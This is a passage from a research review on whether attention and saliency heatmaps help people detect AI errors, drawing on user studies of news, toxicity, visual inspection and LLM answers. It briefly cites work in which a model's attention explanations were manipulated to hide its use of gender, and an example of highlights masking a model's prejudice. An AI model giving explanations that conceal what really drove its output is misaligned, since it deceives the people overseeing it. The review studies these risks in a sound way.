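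Lower agreement would be a benefit if people had mostly rejected the wrong advice. The paper doesn't report agreement with right and wrong advice separately. But 75% of the advice was right and the heatmap group agreed with 51% of all advice, so even if they never followed wrong advice, they followed at most 51/75, or 68%, of the right advice. If people instead rejected advice at random, a drop in agreement from 70% to 51% would lower the share of stories they judged correctly from 60% to about 50%, using the formula from the earlier example of 100 cases.

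Part of the drop may have come from people losing interest in the advice rather than rejecting it. Each story's advice stayed hidden until people clicked on it, and the story counted towards agreement only if they had clicked. People with attention heatmaps opened the advice significantly less often than people with all the explanations.

The paper doesn't report how accurately the heatmap group judged the news itself. Of the stories people shared, 68.4% were true when they had no AI and 75.1% when they had the AI and all its explanations. This difference is borderline significant (p = 0.050), and the explanations did not significantly improve on the AI's advice alone.

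People did learn something from the heatmaps. When asked how the AI reasoned, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of those without explanations. But the heatmap group still predicted the AI's output little better than a coin flip would. The heatmaps may also have given them too low an opinion of the AI. Mohseni and colleagues report that people lost trust when they found that the system relied only on keywords, but one of the four classifiers also used each article's source, which the heatmap didn't show.

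### Toxic comments

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) is a larger and better controlled experiment. Its 480 participants judged comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with or without advice from a model and with or without red highlights.

The model consists of two recurrent networks. The first picks words from the comment, and the second rates how toxic the comment is from those words alone. The first network either picks a word or doesn't, a design called hard attention, so the highlights show which words were picked rather than graded attention weights. Training encouraged it to pick everything toxic and as little else as possible, so comments that the model rated harmless had few or no highlights.

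Participants estimated what percentage of other people would call each comment toxic, choosing among four ranges from "0 to 25%" to "75 to 100%". The researchers determined the right range by asking 54 people about each comment. They included many comments that the model had misjudged so that participants couldn't do better just by trusting it more. The model chose the right range only 37.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for people without help.

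The table gives the results for four of the six groups, each with 80 people. The last column, calculated from the two error rates, is a standard measure of discrimination:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of toxic comments that people called toxic, $F$ is the share of harmless comments they called toxic, and $z$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Someone who can't tell the two apart has a $d'$ of 0. In the standard model behind the measure, $d'$ stays the same when a person only becomes more or less willing to say "toxic".

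| Shown with the comment | Right range | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 | 1.51 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 | 1.49 |
| Advice | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 | 1.48 |
| Advice and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 | 1.51 |

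Advice raised agreement by ten points. People followed it whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy rose on comments that the model had judged correctly and fell on the others. Adding highlights to the advice changed neither agreement nor accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

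Highlights without advice significantly increased the share of toxic comments people missed and reduced the share of harmless ones they called toxic. People became less willing to call a comment toxic, but their ability to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, measured by $d'$, hardly changed. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the red words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere.

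A similar pattern appeared when people saw both advice and highlights. They agreed less with the model when it called a comment toxic, and more when it called one harmless and highlighted little or nothing. So they questioned the highlights they saw, but took a lack of highlights as a sign that the comment was harmless.

A highlighted word might lead readers to doubt a prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines a harmful-content detector with SHAP, a method that assigns each word in the text a share of the prediction. When the detector wrongly called a comment toxic, the highlights sometimes fell on a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context. A reader who knows the context can dismiss such a highlight. But a correct prediction can also rest on a single word, so readers who doubt every highlight that looks like weak evidence will also reject correct predictions.

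The only clear benefit of highlights was speed. Advice without highlights slowed people down by almost two seconds per comment, and adding highlights removed the delay. Another group saw highlights on words that a much simpler classifier had learned to treat as toxic regardless of context, and they were about as fast and accurate as people who saw the network's own highlights. This comparison could have missed a difference, though, because about half the comments had little or no highlighting in either version.

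Written explanations may work better than highlights when a comment is offensive because of what it implies. A highlight can draw attention to the words that carry an insinuation, but the reader still has to work out what they imply. In *BiasX* (2023), an experiment with more than 450 participants, written explanations helped people detect subtly toxic posts.

### A box around the faulty chocolate

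The experiments described so far required people to judge what a text means. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) used a task in which checking the marked place can show whether the AI is right. Participants looked at pictures of a mould with 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars had a small defect. Before each picture, a message gave the AI's verdict. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed defect whenever the AI had reported one.

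The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand instead of using a real AI, so they could control each kind of error. They ran two experiments with 30 people each. The second used only fractures, the defect people had found hardest to spot in the first.

| What was in the picture | Errors in experiment 1, no box | Errors in experiment 1, with boxes | Errors in experiment 2, no box | Errors in experiment 2, with boxes |
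|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault reported, box on the fault | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault reported, box on an intact bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault that the AI missed | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, but the AI reported one | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| No fault, and the AI reported none | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the first two rows show significant differences. Without boxes, these rows describe the same situation, since in both the AI correctly reports a fault and shows no location.

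When the rows are weighted by their number of trials, boxes in the second experiment raised acceptance of right verdicts from 76% to 91% and acceptance of wrong ones from 26% to 29%. The average of the rates at which people accepted right verdicts and rejected wrong ones rose from 75% to 81%. In the first experiment, it rose from 85% to 88%. The boxes made people trust the AI more and also helped them tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, mostly because people could look inside the box and see the fault.

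The same habit misled people when the box was in the wrong place. If they saw an intact bar in the box, they tended to conclude that the AI was wrong and the chocolate was fine. This was correct when there was no fault, and in the second experiment they answered one second faster than they did without a box. But they often drew the same conclusion when the AI was right about the fault and only the box was misplaced, calling the faulty chocolate fine 54% of the time in the second experiment.

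Müller and colleagues also tracked people's eye movements. In the second experiment, people spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould when the box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box and 75% of trials without a box. Most people searched beyond the misplaced box but stopped too early, which explains why they made more errors. They weren't significantly faster because they spent the time saved inspecting the empty box.

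People don't always trust a model less when its map looks wrong. In the experiment by Chu, Roy and Andreas, random maps didn't significantly reduce reliance on the network's age estimates. Müller and colleagues point out that if a heatmap for "dog" highlighted the grass, people would still believe the animal was a dog because they could see it. A fracture in one of 81 bars is much harder to find, so people check only the place the AI highlighted.

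In these experiments, 70 boxes were in the right place for every 15 misplaced ones that accompanied a real fault. The average error rate therefore fell by about half in the second experiment, from 24.3% to 12.5%. Real heatmaps may be misplaced much more often, even when the model's answer is right. The boxes were also small and definite, and defects were easy to recognise once seen. A heatmap with several pale patches would give people more places to check and make it less clear when to reject the verdict.

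### Shading instead of boxes

Radiologists have long worked with software that marks suspicious areas, and earlier studies of such marks found similar problems. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (Kneusel and Mozer, 2016) reviews several of them. In one, circles on chest X-rays helped doctors judge the circled area but made them worse at detecting tumours elsewhere. In another, on mammograms, a mark in the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as no mark.

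Kneusel and Mozer thought graded shading might avoid this problem, because it shows how confident the classifier is about every part of the image. They asked people to find a McDonald's restaurant in black-and-white satellite photographs. The classifier, a convolutional network, estimated the probability that each small area contained one. People saw the photograph with stronger red where the probability was higher, with boxes around the likeliest places, or with no marks. The shading showed these probabilities, not attention weights.

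In one experiment, 90 people clicked until they found the restaurant or gave up. They found 43.9% of the restaurants without marks, 62.8% with boxes and 70.7% with shading. Boxes didn't significantly reduce detection of restaurants to which the network had assigned a low probability, so the drop reported for X-rays didn't appear here. Shading even helped people find these restaurants, perhaps because even a faint tint is a clue, whereas a place without a box looks like any other unmarked place.

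Another 90 people did a harder version, in which they could submit only one location and learned afterwards whether it was right. Both kinds of marks made them more likely to report a restaurant where there was none, but also helped them find more real ones (18% without marks, 29% with boxes and 34% with shading). The gain outweighed the extra false alarms, raising average $d'$ from 2.07 without marks to 2.45 with boxes and 2.60 with shading. People with marks also did better than the network alone, which scored between 2.0 and 2.2. The advantage of shading over boxes was of borderline significance (p = 0.057).

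An attention heatmap looks like this kind of shading but shows something different. If a photograph contains no restaurant, a good classifier assigns a low probability everywhere, so the whole picture stays pale. Attention weights are only relative to each other, so a heatmap can show a strong patch even when the photograph contains no restaurant.

Highlights are also less useful when people can recognise what is highlighted but the correct answer is disputable. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), a network answered "lemon" for a photograph officially labelled "pot pie". A box around the lemon pulp made the answer look more correct, which is reasonable because the network had evidently found a lemon. In one of two sets of pictures, boxes raised the average correctness rating for ambiguous cases like this from 2.83 to 3.04. The evidence is weak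 because the researchers selected these cases after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test (p = 0.036). Still, the example shows how a box can justify an answer that counts as wrong, by showing the part of the picture it was based on.

### Explanations for fact-checkers

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) compared highlights with other kinds of help in fact-checking. In the study, 406 people, including crowd workers and journalists, judged news articles while seeing an AI's truthfulness rating. One group saw only the rating. A second also saw a readability score and two kinds of highlights, yellow for claims worth checking and cyan for emotional or manipulative language. A third saw a written justification by human experts. The highlights describe the article and don't show attention weights.

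People rated both highlights and written explanations as significantly more useful and understandable than the plain rating. In answers to open questions, 20.3% of people with the plain rating asked for more information about how the AI had reached its score, compared with 10.0% with highlights and 8.3% with written explanations. But accuracy didn't improve consistently. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but so was the variation between people.

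Schmitt and colleagues warn that explanations can make people overconfident. This is plausible, but their results don't separate cases where the AI's rating was right from those where it was wrong, so we can't tell from them whether the highlights had this effect. When the researchers asked what people normally use to judge an article, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation, which neither highlight colour indicates.

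In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and Shklovski (2026) varied the explanation, the AI's stated certainty and whether its advice was right. People used the underlying evidence to check the AI in every condition. This is sensible when an explanation describes the model's reasoning but doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### Highlighted words in language-model answers

When a language model answers in a paragraph, a display can also colour the words of the answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could check them through links or a web search.

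One group saw the words on a red background whose strength indicated uncertainty. A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. If a word consists of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, its uncertainty score is

$$u = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

For a word of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, this comes to 0.29. Strong colour in this display means the model was unsure of the word, whereas in an attention heatmap it means the model gave the word a lot of weight.

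One group saw uncertain words highlighted, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often, although it was meant to make them careful. The other two displays didn't increase agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. No display reliably improved accuracy.

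Because half the answers were wrong, a general rise in agreement would produce this result, although Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may also have been too hard for any display to help much. The three displays differed in design and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so something other than colouring single words may have caused the effect.

Agreement may have been higher because language models are often confident when they are wrong, and the researchers deliberately didn't select answers with good uncertainty scores. A wrong answer with little red in it may have looked as though it had passed a check, much as comments without highlights looked harmless to participants in Carton and colleagues' study.

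The scores are also easy to misread. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that they show uncertainty about tokens, not meaning. A model may split its probability between "begins" and "starts", which makes no difference to the reader, yet assign a high probability to the wrong drug name. The paper also cites an earlier finding that such highlights reduced overreliance in information search, so the increase in agreement may not occur in every task.

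Some displays give people outside evidence to check an answer against. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct. Search results and short excerpts of evidence helped without causing overreliance, but adding the AI's verdict and confidence did cause it. This makes sense because people can check a sentence against an excerpt, while a confidence score mainly gives them a reason to go along with the AI. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), AI help made people more confident in their labels for biased news, regardless of the type of explanation or whether the AI's label matched the reference label.

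None of these experiments coloured an answer by the model's attention weights, or highlighted the passages of a source that supported it. The design of *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) could be adapted to test either. People judge facts that an AI has extracted from science news, about 30% of which are wrong. They see the original document, the three most relevant passages or a written explanation from a language model. The researchers record how often people accept the AI's answers and how often they judge them correctly. Adding a group that sees the same three passages highlighted in the full document would show whether highlighting helps more than providing the passages alone.

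## Why do heatmaps convince people whom they do not help?

People sometimes find a heatmap convincing even when it gives them almost no information. Baer, Zhang and colleagues showed people badly misplaced highlights from an AI. More than a third of them said they understood the AI, though hardly any of them could predict what it would do. In a study by Chu, Roy and Andreas, workers guessing people's ages rated random maps almost as highly as the network's own. But heatmaps don't convince everyone. Five medical experts gave attention highlights low ratings, and people judging news stories thought less of an AI when they saw its attention weights.

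Researchers have suggested that viewers mistake the highlights for the reasons a person would have, that they judge an explanation by whether they agree with the model's answer, that any explanation reassures them, and that they misread the colours. Hardly anyone has tested these ideas on attention heatmaps, and most of the evidence comes from other saliency maps, bar charts and written explanations.

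### Reading human reasons into highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, start from research on how people explain behaviour. Someone who says that a woman drank water because she was thirsty names a cause and also credits her with a goal. Crediting someone with goals and beliefs is called social attribution, and they argue that people do it with models too. People usually highlight a text either to summarise it before making a decision or to mark evidence for a decision already made, and readers of a heatmap assume that the model did one or the other.

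Jacovi and Goldberg discuss models in which one network selects words and another makes a prediction from those words alone, the design that Carton and colleagues used for toxic comments. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because the second network receives no other input. But the first network may already have computed an answer and selected a word that leads the second to predict it. In one invented example, two models classify a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights a summary of the review. A reader can see from the summary how someone might reach that verdict, but "nice" shows only the verdict itself. In another example, a model rates a film review as negative because the review mentions Iran, but the model highlights "disappointed", so a reader would mistake prejudice for an innocent error.

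Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether highlights can carry hidden information by training a separate network to guess a model's answer from the positions of its highlights alone. It was right 54 to 69% of the time on one set of film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 35 to 42% of the time on news articles with four possible topics. This could have an innocent explanation, such as reviewers tending to put praise and criticism in different places. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the result doesn't prove the models used the positions. They also didn't test human readers, so their account of what readers assume is only an argument.

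If they are right, people can easily misread attention heatmaps, because neither assumption holds for them. The network computes the weights while producing its answer, rather than collecting them afterwards as evidence. It also uses the words with small weights, so the strongly coloured words aren't a summary of what it read.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) ran a small test with real attention weights in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. Three participants attributed 66% of predictions to gender when they saw the original highlights and none when they saw altered ones, though both models used gender. Participants in Carton and colleagues' experiment seem to have drawn a similar conclusion from missing highlights when they assumed an unmarked comment was harmless.

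The word "attention" may encourage such readings. In everyday speech, paying attention to something means noticing it and thinking about it, so "the model attended to 'tedious'" sounds like the start of a reason. This is also untested, since none of the experiments showed people the same heatmap under different names. The closest test is *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), which compared human-like and plain descriptions of AI systems. In the first of its two studies, people made 2,505 choices about which system they would personally trust, and they chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time. Human-like wording evidently doesn't raise trust much in general, but it could still change what people think a highlight means.

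### Maps made from human choices

If viewers look for human reasons in a map, they should prefer maps that mark what a person would mark. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues compared two kinds of human map with two made from a network. They call all four "attention maps", but none shows attention weights. They made the human maps by tracking where 25 people looked while classifying a photograph, and by having the same people outline the area they considered most relevant. The network's maps came from Grad-CAM and from XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over connected regions of the image.

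Participants saw each photograph with all but the most important 5% blacked out, and decided whether it matched a label such as "lighthouse" or "desert". In the second experiment, 24 people did this with easily confused labels, such as "lighthouse" and "windmill". Afterwards, 32 people from the first two experiments rated how well each visible part showed its category. None of the participants knew that some of the maps came from people. The researchers also gave the same fragments to the network, and counted its answer as a success if the correct category was among its five best guesses out of 365.

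| Source of the map | People's errors | People's rating (out of 10) | Network's success on lighthouses and windmills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people looked | 7.7% | 7.9 | 35% |
| What people outlined | 7.8% | 7.8 | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 7.0 | 30% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 6.3 | 50% |

People did better with the human maps and rated them higher, but not for every kind of picture. For offices and dining rooms, Grad-CAM did as well as the human maps, with 6.0% errors and a rating of 7.2. It did badly on lighthouses and windmills, where it often showed the base of the building and left out the more distinctive upper part. People apparently responded to what they could recognise in the fragment, which the human maps showed more reliably.

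The ratings measure how well a fragment shows a lighthouse, not how far people trust the network. They are still a warning for studies that ask people whether a map looks right, because outlines drawn by people who had never seen the network's output were rated higher than both maps computed from it. Even the network recognised more lighthouses and windmills from the outlines than from its own maps, though this result rests on only 20 photographs. People recognised most of the offices and dining rooms from the fragments, while the network recognised none.

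### Agreeing with the answer

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, the argument "All birds are animals, and no animals can fly, so no birds can fly" is valid. The same argument about cats is also valid, but people reject the one about birds more often. If viewers judge heatmaps this way, they will find a heatmap convincing when they already agree with the model's answer.

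González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied this with models that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. One was a good model based on BERT, and another was trained to follow an absurd rule of answering with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. In the first experiment, 123 online workers predicted the models' answers and saw the real answer after each prediction. Some workers also saw the ten highest-scoring words highlighted. The scores came from plain gradients or integrated gradients, not from attention weights. Each person made about 35 predictions, and the researchers left out the first 15 as practice.

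| Highlights | Absurd rule: matched the model | Absurd rule: gave the true answer | Good model: matched the model | Good model: gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 48% | 45% | 46% |
| Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% | 84% | 88% |
| Plain gradients | 69% | 6% | 79% | 81% |

Without highlights, people kept answering the questions themselves and never discovered the rule, despite the feedback. Highlights moved them towards the model's answers, but people saw these highlights on the passage they were judging. The highlights marked the words that most influenced where the model's answer began and ended, so they may often have included the answer. When predicting the good model, people found surprisingly few of the true answers without highlights, 46% compared with 88% with integrated gradients. The highlights evidently helped them find the answer in the passage or made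 them try harder.

González and colleagues note that integrated gradients did better for the good model and plain gradients for the absurd one, so a study with only a good model would have given a misleading impression of which method helps. They found a similar problem with passages that had an added sentence designed to fool models but not people. When people used plain gradients to predict the good model's answer, they gave the true answer 60% of the time and the model's answer only 49% of the time.

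In the second experiment, 48 people saw two models' highlights side by side and chose the model that would do better in general.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good model and absurd rule | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Good model and mediocre model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

The mediocre model scored about 20 points below the good one on a standard measure, yet people shown integrated gradients could not tell which was better. In about half of their comments on this comparison, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. People shown plain gradients made this complaint in only about 15% of their comments.

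These results fit the idea that people compare highlights with what they would have marked themselves. That comparison works when one model's highlights are absurd but is less reliable when both models' highlights are partly sensible. But neither experiment measured whether people found the highlights convincing. Preferring a model that seems to use relevant words is also a reasonable strategy, not necessarily a bias. A direct test would show the same highlights to people who agree with the model's answer and people who don't. The closest result is from Alipour and colleagues, who found that explanations people rated as helpful misled them when the model was wrong.

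Belief bias can't explain why an explanation convinces someone with no opinion about the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by how well they knew the problems an AI had solved. People who knew the answer could check the AI without an explanation, but those who could not solve the problem did much better with the AI's reasoning, a summary of it, or arguments for and against the answer than with the answer alone. Written arguments give such people something to check, whereas a heatmap gives them little beyond a set of highlighted words.

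### Does any explanation reassure?

A placebic explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information. If it raises trust as much as a real one, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) included such a control in an experiment with 796 online workers. The workers compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and chose the one they thought would be more accurate on new listings. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The new listings were in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

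The explanations were bar charts showing how much each feature, such as the number of bedrooms, contributed to the prediction. Some workers saw bars with random values, while others saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models, or from SHAP applied to a more complex model. The models used either 19 or 27 features.

| Source of the bars | Correct with 19 features | Correct with the longer list | Overall |
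|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Dinu and colleagues suggest that random bars only seemed to help with the longer list because the screen also showed how far each model had missed the price of one listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller miss would give the right answer in five of ten cases with 19 features and six of ten with the longer list, and people shown random bars scored almost exactly that. Without this control, a score of 60% might have been taken as evidence that the bars were useful.

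SHAP did better than random bars with the longer list, so real content can help. But the choice was also clearer there, because the two models explained by SHAP scored 0.65 and 0.29 on the new listings, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the two ridge models. With 19 features, the ridge models were nearly tied at 0.448 and 0.440, so it is not surprising that people did little better than chance.

This experiment measured how well people chose, not how much they trusted the models, so it can't show whether random bars reassured anyone. It also had no group without bars. Studies of trust have had mixed results. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, cite an experiment by Lai and Tan in which random heatmaps increased people's trust in a model's predictions. But in the experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, random highlights on tweets lowered trust in one of the classifiers.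 *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews a study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI, and another in which they made human moderators, but not AI moderators, seem less biased.

Real explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people. Participants accepted more of a model's recommendations, including wrong ones, when they saw explanations. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust rose whether people got rules, a picture or written text. Because all three formats had real content, it is unclear whether that content raised trust or whether any explanation would have.

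Two other experiments count against a general placebo effect. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations of an AI's decisions. Explanations that gave a range of values significantly increased trust and understanding compared with no explanation, but those that gave a single value did not. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people welcomed explanations of an AI's advice and spent time looking at them, but did not accept significantly more of the advice or become significantly more confident in their decisions.

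An empty explanation may be more likely to reassure people when they can't easily see that it is empty. Anyone can tell that a highlighted "the" has little to do with whether a tweet is offensive, but it is harder to tell whether a few coloured spots on a face have anything to do with the person's age. If so, heatmaps should mislead people most on material they don't know well. None of these experiments compared attention heatmaps with random ones, so it is still a guess that attention heatmaps have a placebo effect.

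### Misreading coloured words

Even someone who tries to read a heatmap as intended may get it wrong. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) asked 50 online workers to read 150 short reviews each. The words had red backgrounds of different strengths, and the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important one of the words had been to the model. The strength of the red was meant to show this importance, so any other influence on the ratings was a distortion. The colours in this first study were random, so the researchers could separate the effect of colour from the effects of the words.

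They fitted a statistical model to the 7,500 ratings. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{person} + \text{sentence}$$

Each $f$ is a curve estimated from the data. The last two terms allow for people who rate everything highly and for sentences that attract high ratings. If people read the colours perfectly, every curve except the one for colour would be flat.

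Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people did mostly read the heatmap. But ratings rose with word length too, up to about eight letters, and then fell. The rise may be because longer words have a larger coloured area. People rated the same shade as less important in a longer sentence, perhaps because they had more shades to compare it with. Ratings also drifted upwards as people worked through the reviews.

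Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, who rated words in a supposed fact-checking task. They then ran a third study with 60 people, using colours based on integrated gradients.

| Property that affected ratings | English reviews, random colours | German fact-checking, random colours | English reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
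| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Strength of colour relative to the rest of the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | yes | not tested | no |
| How common the word is | no | no | yes |
| Place in the sentence, capital letters, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Word length was the only factor that affected how people read a word's colour in all three studies. The third study had 3,000 ratings of ordinary coloured text, compared with 7,500 in the first, so it could have missed some of the effects that the first one found. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the surrounding words also affect how people read a word's colour.

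The effect of meaning is the most relevant to why heatmaps convince people. In the first study, strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than their colour justified. People seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would be important. Another said of an almost colourless surname that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name", which is the kind of human reading that Jacovi and Goldberg have in mind. Such readers play down highlights that make no sense to them and add importance to the words they would have chosen, so the heatmap seems more sensible to them than it is.

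Schuff and colleagues tried two corrections in the third study. First, they replaced the colours with bars of different heights but the same width for every word. This removed the effect of word length but few of the other distortions, and the medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study disliked bars. Second, Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model to strengthen colours that people were likely to underestimate and weaken those they were likely to overestimate. This removed the upward drift but replaced the old effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting.

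The researchers didn't use attention weights, but this matters less here than elsewhere because two of the studies used random colours. Their results concern how people read coloured words, so they should apply to attention heatmaps in the same format. Schuff and colleagues measured perceived importance, not trust, so they didn't test whether misreading makes heatmaps more convincing, though that is a plausible inference.

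### Convincing because the model is usually right

People may be right to find heatmaps convincing. Most models in everyday use are right most of the time, and sensible highlights can be a sign of a sensible model. The workers who could tell the good reading model from the absurd one by its highlights were using this clue correctly. Someone who trusts a good model after seeing a sensible-looking heatmap will usually be right.

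But this experience can't show that the heatmap deserves the credit. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 cases, and its heatmap looks sensible on 80% of the cases whether the answer is right or wrong:

| Heatmap | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| Looks strange | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Suppose a model answers nine in ten questions correctly, whether its heatmap looks sensible or strange. A viewer who trusts the answers with sensible heatmaps will be right nine times in ten, and may conclude that checking the heatmap works. To discover that it doesn't, the viewer would also have to count how often the answers with strange heatmaps are right. The visual question answering model that Ray, Cogswell and colleagues studied came close to this case.

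The model's success may therefore explain how people come to trust heatmaps, but it doesn't make the heatmaps informative. It also can't explain two findings. People in Schuff and colleagues' first study read their own opinions into random colours even though they had no record of right answers to go by. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people still said they understood the AI after practice trials had just shown them how badly they predicted it.

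### An experiment to separate the causes

The proposed causes lead to different predictions, and a single experiment with real attention heatmaps could compare them. Participants would first judge a set of film reviews themselves. They would then see a classifier's answer for each review, decide whether to accept it, and rate how convincing the explanation was. Half of the answers would be wrong. One group would see no heatmap, a second would see the classifier's attention weights, and a third would see the weights from an unrelated review. A fourth would see the words that people had marked as the best reasons for the classifier's answer, whether or not it was right.

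The researchers would also vary three things independently. They could describe the highlights either as "what the model paid attention to" or as weights in an average, and display them as colours or bars. Before the test, participants would practise, with feedback, on a classifier that was right either 90% or 50% of the time.

| Why heatmaps convince people | What the experiment should show |
|---|---|
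| Viewers read human reasons into them | Words marked by people convince most, and the word "attention" strengthens the effect of the classifier's own weights |
| Viewers already agree with the answer | The same heatmap gets higher ratings from people who had given that answer themselves |
| Any explanation reassures | Weights from an unrelated review convince as much as the real ones, and more people accept the answer than without a heatmap |
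| Viewers misread the colours | Bars convince less than colours, especially when the strongest colours fall on long words |
| The model is usually right | Heatmaps lose their effect after practice with the classifier that is often wrong |

Several causes may act together, so the experiment should estimate the size of each effect. Agreement with the answer needs particular care, because people have good reason to accept an answer they had already reached. The experiment should compare how much a heatmap increases acceptance among people who agreed with the classifier and among people who didn't.

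Such an experiment could detect the main effects with a moderate number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong answers, two groups would each need about 385 independent judgments. If each person judged 20 wrong answers and 5% of the variation came from differences between people, the design effect would be 1.95, so each group would need about 38 people. Testing whether one cause strengthens another would take many more people.
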